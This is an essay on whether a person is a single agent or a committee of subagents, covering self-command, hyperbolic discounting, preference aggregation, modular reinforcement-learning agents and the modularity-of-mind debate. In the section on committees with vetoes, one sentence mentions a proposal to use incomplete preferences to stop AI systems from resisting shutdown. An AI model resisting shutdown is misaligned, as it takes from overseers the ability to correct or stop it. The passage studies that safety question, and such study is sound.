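The two drives in Hearn's creature take turns using one body and never try to outwit each other, but people sometimes seem to outwit themselves. Schelling (1978), in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, describes smokers who carry no cigarettes, so that they have to beg for each one, and dieters who get a doctor to wire their jaws shut. Schelling, an economist who had studied bargaining and military strategy, thinks such people behave like two people. One wants clean lungs and a long life, and the other adores tobacco. The first is in control most of the time, but the second needs only occasional control to spoil the plan. On this view, each is a subagent, a part with its own preferences or goals within one decision-maker.

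Schelling's Tanner lecture, *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, concerns cases in which a person's preferences change by the time they make a decision. The person knows in advance how they will choose, and would choose differently if they could settle the matter early. *The intimate contest for self-command* (Schelling, 1980) opens with the lines of Homer's *Odyssey* in which Circe tells Ulysses to have his sailors tie him up if he wants to hear the Sirens sing. *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice* lists more ordinary tactics, such as ordering lunch in advance or throwing the car keys into the darkness.

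Paying to have fewer options is good evidence of a conflict, since people don't usually do it. It is weaker evidence of two agents, because a second agent would make plans too. Someone who throws away a packet of cigarettes on Sunday is planning around what they will do on Monday, but on Monday they usually just want a cigarette. The side that gives in to temptation looks most like an agent when it involves planning, as when a drinker hides a bottle for later.

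### Planners, doers and later selves

The economists Hersh Shefrin and Richard Thaler turned the contest into a formal model. They published it as a working paper, *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1977), and then in a journal in 1981. Shefrin (2025) describes it as the first formal economic model in which two systems make one person's decisions. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), explaining Thaler's Nobel prize, describes the individual in the model as both a short-sighted "doer" and a planner who looks further ahead.

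Suppose someone has $300 to last three months. In Shefrin and Thaler's model, the first month's doer cares only about that month and would spend it all, while the planner would like to spend $100 a month. The planner can make the doer feel guilty, which makes spending less enjoyable, or put the money in an account that pays out on fixed dates, which removes the choice. They compare the planner to the owner of a firm and the doers to its employees. The comparison explains why people would want a savings account they can't touch, but the doers are very simple agents that have one wish each and never plan. Saying "the doer overspent" therefore adds little to saying that the person spent too much at the time.

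The psychiatrist George Ainslie tries to explain the same behaviour without a planner. Ainslie starts from how people and animals value things that lie in the future. In experiments, the value of a reward falls steeply over the first stretch of delay and more slowly after that, roughly along a hyperbola:

value = amount ÷ (1 + k × delay)

where k is a number that measures impatience. Suppose that k is 1 for a delay measured in days, that an evening's drinking is worth 60 at the time, and that a good day's work tomorrow is worth 100. A day beforehand, the drinking is one day off and worth 60 ÷ 2 = 30, while the work is two days off and worth 100 ÷ 3 = 33, so the person plans to stay sober. When the evening comes, the drinking is worth 60 and the work only 50. The preference has reversed though nothing has changed except the date. If value instead fell by the same percentage each day, whichever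 option was ahead would stay ahead.

The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* notice of Ainslie's *Breakdown of Will* uses the novelist John Cheever as its example. Cheever would make plans in the morning and undermine them in the afternoon. Someone like that eventually comes to see their behaviour as self-defeating, and the difficulty is then getting through the hours when drinking looks better than abstaining.

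Ainslie argues in *Recursive Self-Prediction* that people manage this by treating each choice as a test case for later ones. Suppose the person in the example expects to repeat tonight's choice on the next three nights. They are now choosing between four evenings of drinking, worth 60 + 30 + 20 + 15 = 125, and four days of work, worth 50 + 33 + 25 + 20 = 128, so work is narrowly better. Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any one round but both do better if both cooperate. On this account, willpower is the extra motivation that comes from seeing the whole series at stake.

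The bargain fails if the person expects to drink on the other nights anyway, because tonight's choice is then judged on its own and drinking wins by 60 to 50. Someone who doesn't trust their later selves can still coerce them. *Agents can get stuck in self-distrusting equilibria*, an essay on internal coherence, gives the example of setting alarms on several devices because one is too easy to ignore.

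The comparison with a game is also imperfect, because tomorrow's self can't punish yesterday's for cheating. Only the person's prediction about themselves connects the rounds. I think that makes Ainslie's account the better one for anyone who doubts that a person contains several agents. It explains broken resolutions and bargaining with oneself using one set of rewards and one hyperbolic discount curve, without rival centres in the brain. But it covers only conflicts between what a person wants at different times, and people also want incompatible things at the same moment.

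### Votes that go in circles

Suppose a tired, hungry and ambitious person could go out to dinner, work or go to bed, and each of three drives ranks these options.

| Drive | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | dinner | work | bed |
| Ambition | work | bed | dinner |
| Fatigue | bed | dinner | work |

The rankings are reasonable enough. Hunger prefers work to bed because there are biscuits at the desk, and ambition prefers bed to dinner because sleep helps with tomorrow's work. If the drives vote on two options at a time, dinner beats work, work beats bed, and bed beats dinner, each by two to one. The person as a whole has cyclic preferences, even though each drive's preferences are consistent.

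Somebody could exploit this cycle by charging the person a dollar to swap work for dinner, another to swap dinner for bed and a third to swap bed for work, which would leave them back at work and three dollars poorer. If the person instead compared two options and then compared the winner with the third, whichever option they left until last would win.

In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May found such cycles in people's choices. He asked 62 students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off, the second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor, and the third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students preferred the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Each time they chose the partner who was better on two of the three criteria. Majority rule among the criteria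 would produce this cycle, but a person who counts advantages would also choose this way, even if no part of them had preferences of its own.

The economists Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause pointed out in 1986 that the problem goes beyond majority rule, because Kenneth Arrow's theorem about societies also applies to a person with several rankings. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into one consistent ranking and meet three conditions. The whole must prefer one option to another if every part does. The whole's ranking of two options must depend only on how the parts rank those two. No part may be a dictator, whose preferences always become those of the whole.

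Inside a person, the ban on dictators is the easiest condition to give up, since nobody is wronged if ambition always wins. But then the other drives make no difference, and we may as well describe the person as a single agent with one goal. Minsky's principle of noncompromise avoids the vote by taking control away from both sides of a conflict. A person could also live with cyclic preferences, and *Fairness for multi-self agents* (2023) examines what happens when several such people divide goods. In some economies, no efficient division leaves everyone unambiguously free of envy, and the problem remains if each person merges their objectives into a cyclic ranking.

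### When the parts disagree about facts

Beliefs can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a climber must judge whether a rope is strong enough (p) and long enough (q), and will use it only if both are true. Sight indicates that it is both. Touch indicates that it is strong enough but, from the weight of the coil, too short. Memory indicates that it was long enough last time but had begun to fray.

| Part | p: strong enough | q: long enough | p and q |
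|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | yes | yes | yes |
| Touch | yes | no | no |
| Memory | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If a majority vote among the climber's parts settles each belief, the climber believes that the rope is strong enough and that it is long enough, but denies that it is both. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The court with three judges had the same problem, and a majority vote among language models can have it too.

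The parts could vote only on the premises, p and q, and the climber could then deduce the conclusion. The climber's beliefs would be consistent, and the climber would use the rope, although two of the three parts judged that this was a mistake. If the parts voted only on the conclusion, the climber wouldn't use the rope but couldn't explain what was wrong with it, since most of the parts think it is strong and most think it is long enough. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can always give a complete and consistent set of judgments if it accepts every consistent combination of views, counts all the parts equally and treats every question in the same way.

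A whole that reasons from the premises can therefore hold a belief that most of its parts reject. List and Pettit take this as a reason to regard some groups as agents in their own right, because no simple tally of the members' opinions gives the group's opinion. It is unclear whether this happens in a brain. In the table, sight, touch and memory each reach a verdict on all three questions before anything combines them, but in a brain they may pass on evidence long before reaching any verdict.

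### Adding up the strength of preferences

Arrow's second condition excludes information that a person might have. It allows the collective ranking to depend on the fact that hunger ranks dinner above bed, but not on how strong that preference is. Suppose we can measure strength on a common scale, and hunger gives dinner 9, work 2 and bed 0, ambition gives them 0, 5 and 3, and fatigue gives them 3, 0 and 5. Each drive still ranks the options as it did before. Ranking the options by their totals can't produce a cycle, because numbers have a fixed order. The totals are 12 for dinner, 7 for work and 8 for bed, so the person goes out to dinner.

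In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, adding is the only possibility. Each part must have a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, and must rank gambles by their average utility. The whole must do the same with a utility function W of its own. Finally, if every part is indifferent between two gambles, the whole must be indifferent as well. It follows that

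W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c

where u₁ to uₙ are the utilities of the parts, w₁ to wₙ are fixed weights and c is a constant.

The proof has two main steps. If every part gets the same average utility from one gamble as from another, the two gambles must be equally good for the whole, so W can depend only on the parts' utilities. If a coin toss decides between two gambles, each part's average utility is halfway between what the two gambles offer it, and so is the whole's. A straight-line change in the parts' utilities must therefore produce a straight-line change in W, which means W is a weighted sum of those utilities plus a constant. If the whole also prefers whatever every part prefers, none of the weights needs to be negative.

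Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, which can change which option wins. If we triple ambition's weight in the example, work wins with 17 against 14 for bed and 12 for dinner. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a society may reasonably prefer tossing a coin between two people to handing one of them the prize, even when it cares about both equally, and a weighted sum rules this out. The objection is strong for a group of people, who can complain of unfairness, but weaker for a sum of drives, because hunger is not treated unfairly when ambition wins every evening, although the person may be worse off.

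The theorem also requires the parts to agree on probabilities. If ambition thinks an article will probably succeed and fatigue thinks it will probably fail, both might favour the same gamble for opposite reasons. A whole that ranks gambles by average utility can't always respect such agreement.

### Committees with vetoes

A committee can avoid being exploited without adding up its members' preferences. The AI researcher John Wentworth gives an example in *Why Subagents?* (2019). Someone prefers either pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and likes both toppings together best of all. If offered a swap between pepperoni and mushroom, they keep whichever they have. Their preferences are incomplete, which differs from indifference because an indifferent person would be willing to swap for free. No ordinary utility function describes these preferences, but nobody can charge them for a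 cycle of trades between the two toppings, since they refuse to swap in either direction.

A committee of two members, each with a veto, would behave this way. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, the other only about getting mushrooms, and they agree to a swap only if it leaves neither worse off. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any set of preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. The smallest number of members needed is called the "order dimension" of the preferences, which is two for the pizzas.

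Wentworth's main example is a financial market. Each trader can maximise a utility function while the market as a whole has none, because the market's behaviour depends on how wealth is spread among the traders, which depends on the market's history. Human choices also depend on history, and Wentworth suggests that people approximate committees of utility-maximising subagents that negotiate.

That suggestion goes beyond the mathematics, which shows that a committee can represent a person's choices but not that one exists inside the person. Someone who just dislikes swapping pizzas would make the same choices without a pepperoni faction. To tell the difference, we would have to examine how the person makes decisions, or find a situation in which a real committee would choose differently.

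*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) describes such a situation, and in it Wentworth gives up part of the earlier argument. The two imagine choosing one pizza together. Lorell's utilities are 1 for mushroom, 2 for pepperoni and 3 for anchovy, and Wentworth's are 2, 3 and 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but Wentworth vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy and Lorell vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. So they sometimes end up with mushroom even though they could have reached pepperoni by way of anchovy.

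Keeping every veto can leave both John and David worse off. Suppose they start with mushroom or anchovy, with equal chances, and then get a single offer, which is equally likely to be any of the three toppings. If they keep all their vetoes, they end up with mushroom 2 times in 6, pepperoni 1 time in 6 and anchovy 3 times in 6. Now suppose they sign a contract beforehand. John gives up the veto on anchovy replacing mushroom, and David gives up the veto on pepperoni replacing anchovy. They then end up with mushroom 1 time in 6, pepperoni 2 times in 6 and anchovy 3 times in 6. Both gain one sixth of a point on average.

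The chances won't always balance. If David and John started with anchovy three times as often as with mushroom, David would be giving up anchovy three times as often as John accepted it. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract random. David's promise would take effect with probability one third, so anchovy would be as common as before and the only change would be from mushroom to pepperoni.

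After the contract, the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. Adding David's and John's utilities gives the same order, with totals of 5, 4 and 3. So a committee that can make binding contracts has a reason to turn itself into a single utility maximiser. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that incomplete preferences are unstable. Their conclusion matters for AI safety because the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown.

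Wentworth and Lorell admit several weaknesses in their argument. The members think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and they must agree about which offers are likely to come. I think enforcement is a more serious problem for a person. David and John can hold each other to a contract, but Schelling's smoker is in trouble because tonight's promise doesn't bind tomorrow. Parts of a person might well merge into one agent if they could make binding contracts, but otherwise they may stay at odds for a lifetime. The argument also needs members who gain from signing, so if someone has incomplete preferences but no committee inside, it is unclear who would want the contract.

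### Learning with one goal or with four

All these results concern parts whose preferences are already fixed. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) tests whether separate parts help an agent that still has to learn. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest numerical reward.

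The simulated creature lived on a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different point. It could see the nine squares around it and its own four internal levels, one for each resource. The levels started at 0.5, the ideal was 5, and each fell by 0.004 per step unless the creature was standing on the right resource. It had one life of 30,000 steps to learn to keep all four levels near 5.

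One version had a single neural network, rewarded for reducing the combined shortfall in all four levels. The other had four smaller networks with about the same total number of parameters, 1.09 million. Each was rewarded for maintaining only one level and estimated how much future reward every possible move would bring. The creature chose the move with the highest sum of the four estimates. If the food network gave 3 for left and 1 for right, and the water network gave 0 for left and 4 for right, the creature went right. This amounts to Harsanyi's sum with equal weights.

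The single network needed a long initial period of mostly random moves to learn well, and it improved as the researchers lengthened that period to as much as 10,000 steps. The four networks did as well as the best single networks, or better, with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each network benefits from the exploration that the others cause. When thirst determines where the agent goes, the food network learns about places it wouldn't have led the agent to.

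The researchers also fixed the fourth level at 20 halfway through each life, in 50 runs of each version. The single network lost control of the other three levels and didn't clearly recover, while the four networks carried on. This result is less impressive than it looks, because the two versions had different reward formulas. The single network's reward came from reducing

D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

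where each d is the distance of one level from 5. With the fourth level stuck at 20, d₄ is 15, and closing a gap of 2 in another level reduces D by only about 0.04. The network responsible for that level got a reward of 4 for the same improvement. The single learner may have neglected its other needs because the formula had made them nearly worthless. The result about random moves doesn't depend on the stuck level, so I would give it more weight.

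Dulberg and colleagues ran a larger study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2023). The modular learners again explored without instructions to do so, and they coped better with changing environments and a growing number of needs. The researchers suggest this may explain why people have so often described themselves as made of several selves.

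The four networks come closer to being agents than the drives in Hearn's creature do. Each has its own goal and estimates, and any of them could steer the creature alone, though the food network would steer it to the food and keep it there. None of the networks has the goal of keeping all four levels near 5. By List's conditions, the whole creature is therefore a fairly good candidate for a very simple group agent.

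A newer test separates the benefit of modular design from the benefit of having different goals. Staples (2026), in *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning*, trained a simulated creature to find food while avoiding obstacles and a predator. The modular version had four controllers, for steadying, avoiding, approaching and exploring, and a learned arbiter that decided how much control each had. All four learned from the same reward, so they were specialists and not subagents. Over six runs, the modular version scored an average of −2,799, against −3,778 for a single network with a memory and −4,728 for one without. Its lead over the network with a memory was about as large as the variation between the modular runs, so six runs are only weak evidence of an advantage. Even the best score was poor, since the creature lost at least 25 points for each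 step near the predator.

Having several needs doesn't by itself rule out a single reward either, as *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out, because a fixed formula can merge them into one number. The real advantage of separate parts may come when the needs change. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that animals learn a separate value for each kind of reward and combine them according to current need:

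V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

Here V₁ might be the value of a place as a source of food, and m₁ how hungry the animal is now. If the m's never change, this gives exactly the same values as one learner with one combined reward. If they change, the animal can adjust at once without learning anything new.

Rats do seem to adjust at once. In an experiment that Millidge and colleagues discuss, rats learned that one lever went with sweet juice and another with unpleasantly salty water. The experimenters then mimicked salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced, and the rats went straight to the salt lever. A learner with a single merged value would have avoided that lever until it tasted the salt again. The rats might also have planned ahead using a general understanding of the situation, so their behaviour alone doesn't prove that they store separate values. Millidge and colleagues looked for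 more direct evidence in recordings of 19 dopamine neurons, cells involved in learning from reward, from one monkey. Some responded most to signals for banana and others to signals for juice. If larger recordings confirm the pattern, brains have something like Dulberg's separate networks, and hunger and thirst determine how much each one counts.

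## Specialised modules and general-purpose thought in humans

The parts of a mind can differ in the information they use as well as in their goals. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line with reversed arrowheads at its ends looks longer than an equally long line with ordinary arrowheads. It still looks longer after a person measures both lines and finds that they are equal. The philosopher Jerry Fodor concluded that the process behind the illusion can't use what the person learned by measuring.

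Fodor (1983) called such a process a module in *Modularity of Mind*. *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985) compares a module to a special-purpose computer with its own database. The module can use that database and whatever the senses are currently supplying, but it can't use at least some of the other information the person has. Fodor calls this restriction informational encapsulation.

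Fodor places seeing between reflexes and thought. If an old friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink without working anything out, however sure you are that the friend would never hurt you. Choosing a chess move takes a lot of working out, and it depends on what you believe about your opponent and on whether you are trying to win. Seeing also takes working out, because the eye receives too little information to settle what is out there and the brain has to infer the rest. But your beliefs mostly don't affect what you see, just as they don't affect the blink. Fodor thinks this suits an animal that has to react quickly, because "prejudiced and wishful seeing makes for dead animals".

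The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009, revised 2025) lists the nine features that Fodor expected modules to have. Understanding speech illustrates most of them. It is specific to one domain, and it is mandatory, since English speakers can't hear English as mere noise. It is fast enough that people can repeat what they hear after about a quarter of a second. Listeners are aware of the meaning but not of the steps that led to it. Children everywhere learn to speak on much the same schedule, with single words at about 12 months and complex grammar at about 24. Particular parts of the brain do the work, and damage can remove grammar while leaving other abilities intact. Understanding speech is also encapsulated, meaning that it uses a grammar and a dictionary but little else that the listener knows. The remaining feature is that a module's outputs are "shallow",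 so vision might identify something as a dog but wouldn't identify anything as a proton.

A process doesn't need all nine features to count as a module, but Fodor thinks encapsulation is close to essential because it helps to explain several of the others. An encapsulated process draws on a small database, so it has less to search and can be fast. It also can't take the person's wishes into account, so the person can't stop it at will.

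### How closed is perception?

The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued in 2006 that perception is rarely encapsulated. In the McGurk effect, people watch a video of someone saying "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", and they hear "da". Fodor can explain this by allowing the speech module to take input from the eyes as well as the ears. The double flash illusion is harder for him to explain. People who see one flash with two beeps report two flashes, and it is hard to think of a single specialised process that would deal with both.

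In these effects, one sense influences another. It is harder to show that a belief changes what someone perceives. Fodor insists that the belief must come from outside the module's database and must change how things look or sound, not just what the person concludes afterwards. In one study, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target judged the target to be farther away than people who had thrown a light one. When other researchers asked people to report only how far away the target looked, the difference disappeared, so the effort had probably affected their judgement, not their vision.

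Prinz has better evidence from speech. If a cough replaces the first sound of a word ending in "eel", listeners hear "wheel" when the sentence is about an axle and "peel" when it is about an orange. Fodor could answer that people fall back on guesswork when the signal is damaged. He excludes such cases in advance, which is reasonable but makes his theory harder to refute.

Even the Müller-Lyer illusion affects Western adults more than many other people, and some hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari Desert are nearly immune to it. Years of childhood experience therefore seem to affect how the lines look, but measuring them and learning that they are equal doesn't. The evidence supports a weaker version of Fodor's claim, that most of what a person believes at the time doesn't affect perception.

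### Why Fodor thought reasoning was different

Sperber (2001), in *In Defense of Massive Modularity*, gives an example that also illustrates Fodor's worry that nothing determines in advance which of your beliefs could be relevant to a conclusion. You wake up, see that the street is wet and conclude that it has been raining. But if you remember that someone washes the street on the first of every month, and that today is the first, you don't draw that conclusion. Knowing about a burst pipe or a film crew might matter too.

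Fodor calls belief formation isotropic, meaning that anything a person knows can in principle bear on anything else they believe. A fact of botany might bear on a question in astronomy if someone found the connection. He also calls it Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, because we judge a belief by how well it fits with all our others. If the street is wet, a neighbour who secretly sprayed all of it with a hose would explain the water as well as rain does. We prefer rain because it is simpler and lets us keep more of what we already believe about neighbours, which we can't judge by examining the belief about rain on its own.

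A process limited to its own database could do neither of these things. Fodor concluded that central cognition, which decides what to believe and what to do, is not modular. He was pessimistic about this because he thought that the more a process depends on the rest of the mind, the less scientists understand it.

Fodor's argument relies on an analogy with science, in which thousands of people may spend decades checking one theory against everything else. Someone looking at a wet street considers a few possibilities at most, but the argument works as long as central cognition is fairly open, which is hard to deny. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues instead that a module may use some information from elsewhere in the mind, as long as it can't use all of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Fodor wouldn't call such a process encapsulated. Carruthers has therefore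 shown that central cognition might consist of modules in a looser sense, which leaves Fodor's argument about his own kind of module intact.

### Modules throughout

According to the massive modularity hypothesis, the mind consists largely or entirely of specialised mechanisms, including the parts that reason and plan. In the best-known statement of it, the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides describe the mind as "a confederation of hundreds or thousands of functionally dedicated computers", including ones for recognising faces, reading emotions and detecting cheats (quoted in Samuels 1998, *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*). Samuels's review *Modularity* (2026) groups Minsky's theory with such views.

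Cosmides and Tooby argue that natural selection should have produced a mind full of specialised mechanisms, because these solve the problems our ancestors repeatedly faced, such as finding food and choosing mates, faster and more reliably than general ones. Carruthers adds that complex living things evolve in small steps, which he thinks requires parts that can change separately. But some parts of the body can't change separately. The developmental processes that make human bodies symmetrical also give us two lungs, and the sizes of brain areas seem to depend on one another. *Structural flaws* (2008) argues that even if a modular mind were the best design, this wouldn't show that it had evolved.

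Richard Samuels makes the more basic objection that a mind could use one general mechanism to apply a lot of specialised knowledge, as a single computer can run both a word processor and Tetris. This design, which he calls the Library Model, would have given our ancestors much of the benefit of specialisation, so that benefit is not a reason to believe in hundreds of separate mechanisms.

Carruthers also argues from the cost of computation. Suppose someone wanted to check whether 100 beliefs were consistent by trying every combination of true and false. There are

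2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰

combinations. At a trillion a second, this would take about 40 billion years, roughly three times the age of the universe. Since brains do reach conclusions, Carruthers infers that each process in a brain must have access to only part of what the person knows.

Samuels replied in 2005 that a process can have access to everything without examining everything. A reader can look up any word in a dictionary without reading the whole dictionary. People also use simple rules of thumb. If someone asks which of two foreign cities is larger, you could choose the one you have heard of. *Simple heuristics meet massive modularity* (Carruthers, 2008) concedes that such rules undermine this argument as philosophers usually understand it, and looks for a definition of "module" that would save the conclusion.

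Fodor also raised what he called the input problem. If every module handles only one kind of problem, something general has to decide which module receives each piece of information. The anthropologist Clark Barrett answered with an analogy to enzymes, which float among many molecules and act only on those that fit them. Perceptual systems could likewise put their results in a shared space, where each module would respond only to what suited it. This resembles global workspace theory, in which the brain broadcasts some information to many modules at once. Barrett's proposal solves Fodor's problem, but it requires a shared space that belongs to no single module.

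The specialists would also have to combine their results. Carruthers suggests that language does this, since one sentence can describe a colour and a shape together. In an experiment by Linda Hermer and Elizabeth Spelke, toddlers watched someone hide a toy in a corner of a rectangular room with one blue wall. After being turned round until they were disoriented, they searched the correct corner and the diagonally opposite one about equally often. They used the shape of the room but not the colour of the wall. Adults used both, unless they had to repeat speech from a recording at the same time.

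Later experiments weakened this evidence. Toddlers did use the coloured wall when the room was larger, and fish can combine the colour of a wall with the shape of a tank. The psychologist Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested people who had lost most of their grammar through brain damage and found that they could still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs. Language may help people combine information, but they don't seem to need it to do so.

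### Catching cheats

The most famous evidence for a module in central cognition comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1966. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards you must turn over to test the claim that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would refute the claim, whereas nothing behind the 4 could. About one person in ten gets this right.

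In 1982 the psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students a version of the Wason selection task in which each card described a drinker. The visible sides read "beer", "Coke", "22" and "16", and the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Nearly three quarters of the students correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although none of them solved the version with letters and numbers.

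Cosmides argued in 1989 that the drinking rule is easy because it is a social contract, which allows people to take a benefit only if they meet a requirement. She proposed that humans have evolved a mechanism for detecting people who take the benefit without meeting the requirement. To rule out familiarity as the explanation, she invented a culture with the rule that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. In one version of the story, cassava root was a prized aphrodisiac that only married men could eat, and the tattoo showed that a man was married. In another, the rule only described who ate what. About three quarters of participants solved the first version and about a fifth solved the second.

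A 1992 study by Gerd Gigerenzer and Klaus Hug makes it difficult to explain such results by logic alone. It used the rule that an employee who works at the weekend gets a day off during the week. When participants took the employee's side, 75% looked for people who had worked at the weekend without getting the day off. When they took the employer's side, 61% looked for people who had taken the day off without working at the weekend.

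Fodor replied in 2000 that the hard and easy puzzles are different tasks. In the letter puzzle, people have to test whether a claim is true. In the drinking puzzle, they take the rule for granted and look for who is breaking it, which may be easier whatever the rule is about. Dan Sperber, an anthropologist who strongly defends massive modularity, also thinks the puzzle is poor evidence for a cheater module. With Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto, he got most participants to solve some versions that had nothing to do with cheating. One rule was that if a woman has a child, she has had sex. People easily think of the exception, a virgin mother, so they know what to look for.

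In 2010 Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby reported that people did worse at spotting broken rules when the rule-breaker would gain nothing or had acted by accident. This is good evidence that people look for cheats in particular, and it counts against Fodor's explanation. It is weaker evidence for a separate module, because someone with a general understanding of bargains would also see that an accident isn't cheating.

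### Brain damage and brain scans

More direct evidence for a cheater module comes from one man with brain damage, R.M. The psychologist Valerie Stone and colleagues reported in 2002 that he solved 70% of puzzles about taking precautions, such as wearing gloves for a dangerous job, but only 39% of puzzles about social contracts. People without brain damage did about equally well on both. The two kinds of puzzle have the same logical form, so R.M. had not simply lost the ability to reason. However, Prinz points out that people who struggle with social exchange also have other social difficulties, so the damaged mechanism may do much more than detect cheats.

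Selective losses are much clearer in perception. A woman known as L.M. lost the ability to see movement, and when she poured tea it looked frozen in the air. Some people can no longer recognise faces but still recognise most objects. A man known as C.K. had severe difficulty recognising objects but recognised faces normally. Because face and object recognition can each fail without the other, they probably depend on at least partly separate mechanisms.

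But a selective loss doesn't show that a mechanism evolved for its present job. Brain damage can destroy the ability to read and leave the ability to write, although writing is only about 5,000 years old. Learning must have produced the specialisation, much as training produces specialised units inside language models. *Moving Forward (and Beyond) the Modularity Debate* (Colombo, 2013) separates the question of what parts a mind has from how it came to have them. Evidence from brain damage bears mainly on the first question.

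Other evidence supports Fodor's view that some of the mind is general. The neuroscientist John Duncan coined the term "multiple-demand network" for a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes that become more active during many kinds of difficult task. In 2013 Evelina Fedorenko, Duncan and Nancy Kanwisher tested this with seven tasks, including arithmetic, remembering locations and ignoring distractions. They compared harder and easier conditions within each person, because averaging over different brains can make neighbouring regions appear to overlap. The same small areas responded to difficulty in nearly all the tasks.

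Studying people with brain damage can help show whether a region is needed for a task, which a scan can't do. Alexandra Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues studied 80 patients in 2010 and found that those with more damage to the network had lost more of their ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The total amount of brain damage didn't explain the loss. This is the best evidence against a mind made only of narrow specialists, although the network might still consist of several mechanisms that many tasks share.

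People who are good at one kind of reasoning tend to be good at others, as we would expect if a general mechanism were involved. Carruthers can explain this too, because he allows modules to share parts. Someone with a better shared part would do better at every task that used it.

The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson thinks mental abilities normally share brain circuits. On his theory of neural reuse, evolution and learning put existing circuits to new uses instead of building a new one for each ability. In 2010 he analysed 1,469 brain-imaging experiments in 11 domains, including vision, language, emotion and reasoning. A typical region of the cortex was active in nine of the 11 domains. Broca's area, which neurologists once thought was devoted to producing speech, is also active when people recognise actions or imagine moving.

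However, a large region may contain several specialised ones. In 2012 Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher found areas within Broca's area that responded to language but not to other difficult tasks, next to areas that responded to many kinds of difficult task. Anderson's count is therefore strong evidence against the view that each large region has a single function, but weaker evidence about smaller groups of neurons. He also accepts that several modules could use the same circuits, as several programs can use the same chip, so reuse doesn't rule out encapsulated processes.

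### Where the debate stands

Recent reviews don't settle the debate over modularity. Samuels notes that researchers have based arguments both for and against it on evolution, computational demands and the flexibility of thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assesses the case for modules in perception fairly favourably but reports little evidence from brain damage for modules in reasoning.

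The two sides disagree partly because they often mean different things by "module". Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in Cognition*, define modules by specialised function, not encapsulation. David Pietraszewski and Annie Wertz argued in 2022 that the two sides have therefore been talking past each other. Jonathan Egeland disagreed in 2024, because most defenders of massive modularity also claim that each module deals with a narrow subject, and their opponents deny this. *Beyond modular and non-modular states* (2025) reports that there is still no agreed definition.

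Egeland is right that a dispute remains. If "module" just means a part with a function, Fodor could accept modules throughout the mind, since the multiple-demand network would count as one. The interesting claim is that reasoning about cheats, food and physics depends on separate mechanisms, and the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence for specialisation in perception.

### One thinker or a confederation

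If Fodor is right, a person is one thinker with many specialised modules, not a collection of agents. The modules supply information about the world, and central cognition uses it to form beliefs and make plans. A visual module may represent how things are, but it has no goals, so it doesn't meet List's conditions for an agent.

When Tooby and Cosmides write that each device in a massively modular mind "has its own agenda", the agenda is the job for which natural selection shaped the device. Taken literally, the phrase would make each device a subagent, and the mind would seem closer to a group. But a device can have a job without wanting anything, as a heart does. A cheater detector needs only to distinguish people who have broken a bargain from people who haven't, and the card puzzles provide no evidence that it also has a goal, such as getting cheats punished.

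Fodor defends an older theory of mental faculties in a similar way. The philosopher John Locke had mocked the idea that the will chooses, saying we might as well claim that the singing faculty sings. Fodor answers that it is the person who sings, using whatever faculties they have. Likewise, if a person's reasoning depends on hundreds of modules, it is still the person who reasons.

Still, if there is no central reasoner, we need to explain what makes a person's beliefs coherent. Sperber asks "who or what does the thinking?" and suggests that the whole network does. On his account, many modules are ready to respond to a wet street, but there isn't enough energy for all of them to finish. When you notice the date, the fact about street-washing becomes more prominent, so the module that uses it is more likely to get the resources it needs. The conclusion changes even though no part of the mind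 has surveyed all the evidence. *Modularity and relevance* develops the idea and argues that the brain can direct its resources to relevant information without first calculating how relevant it is.

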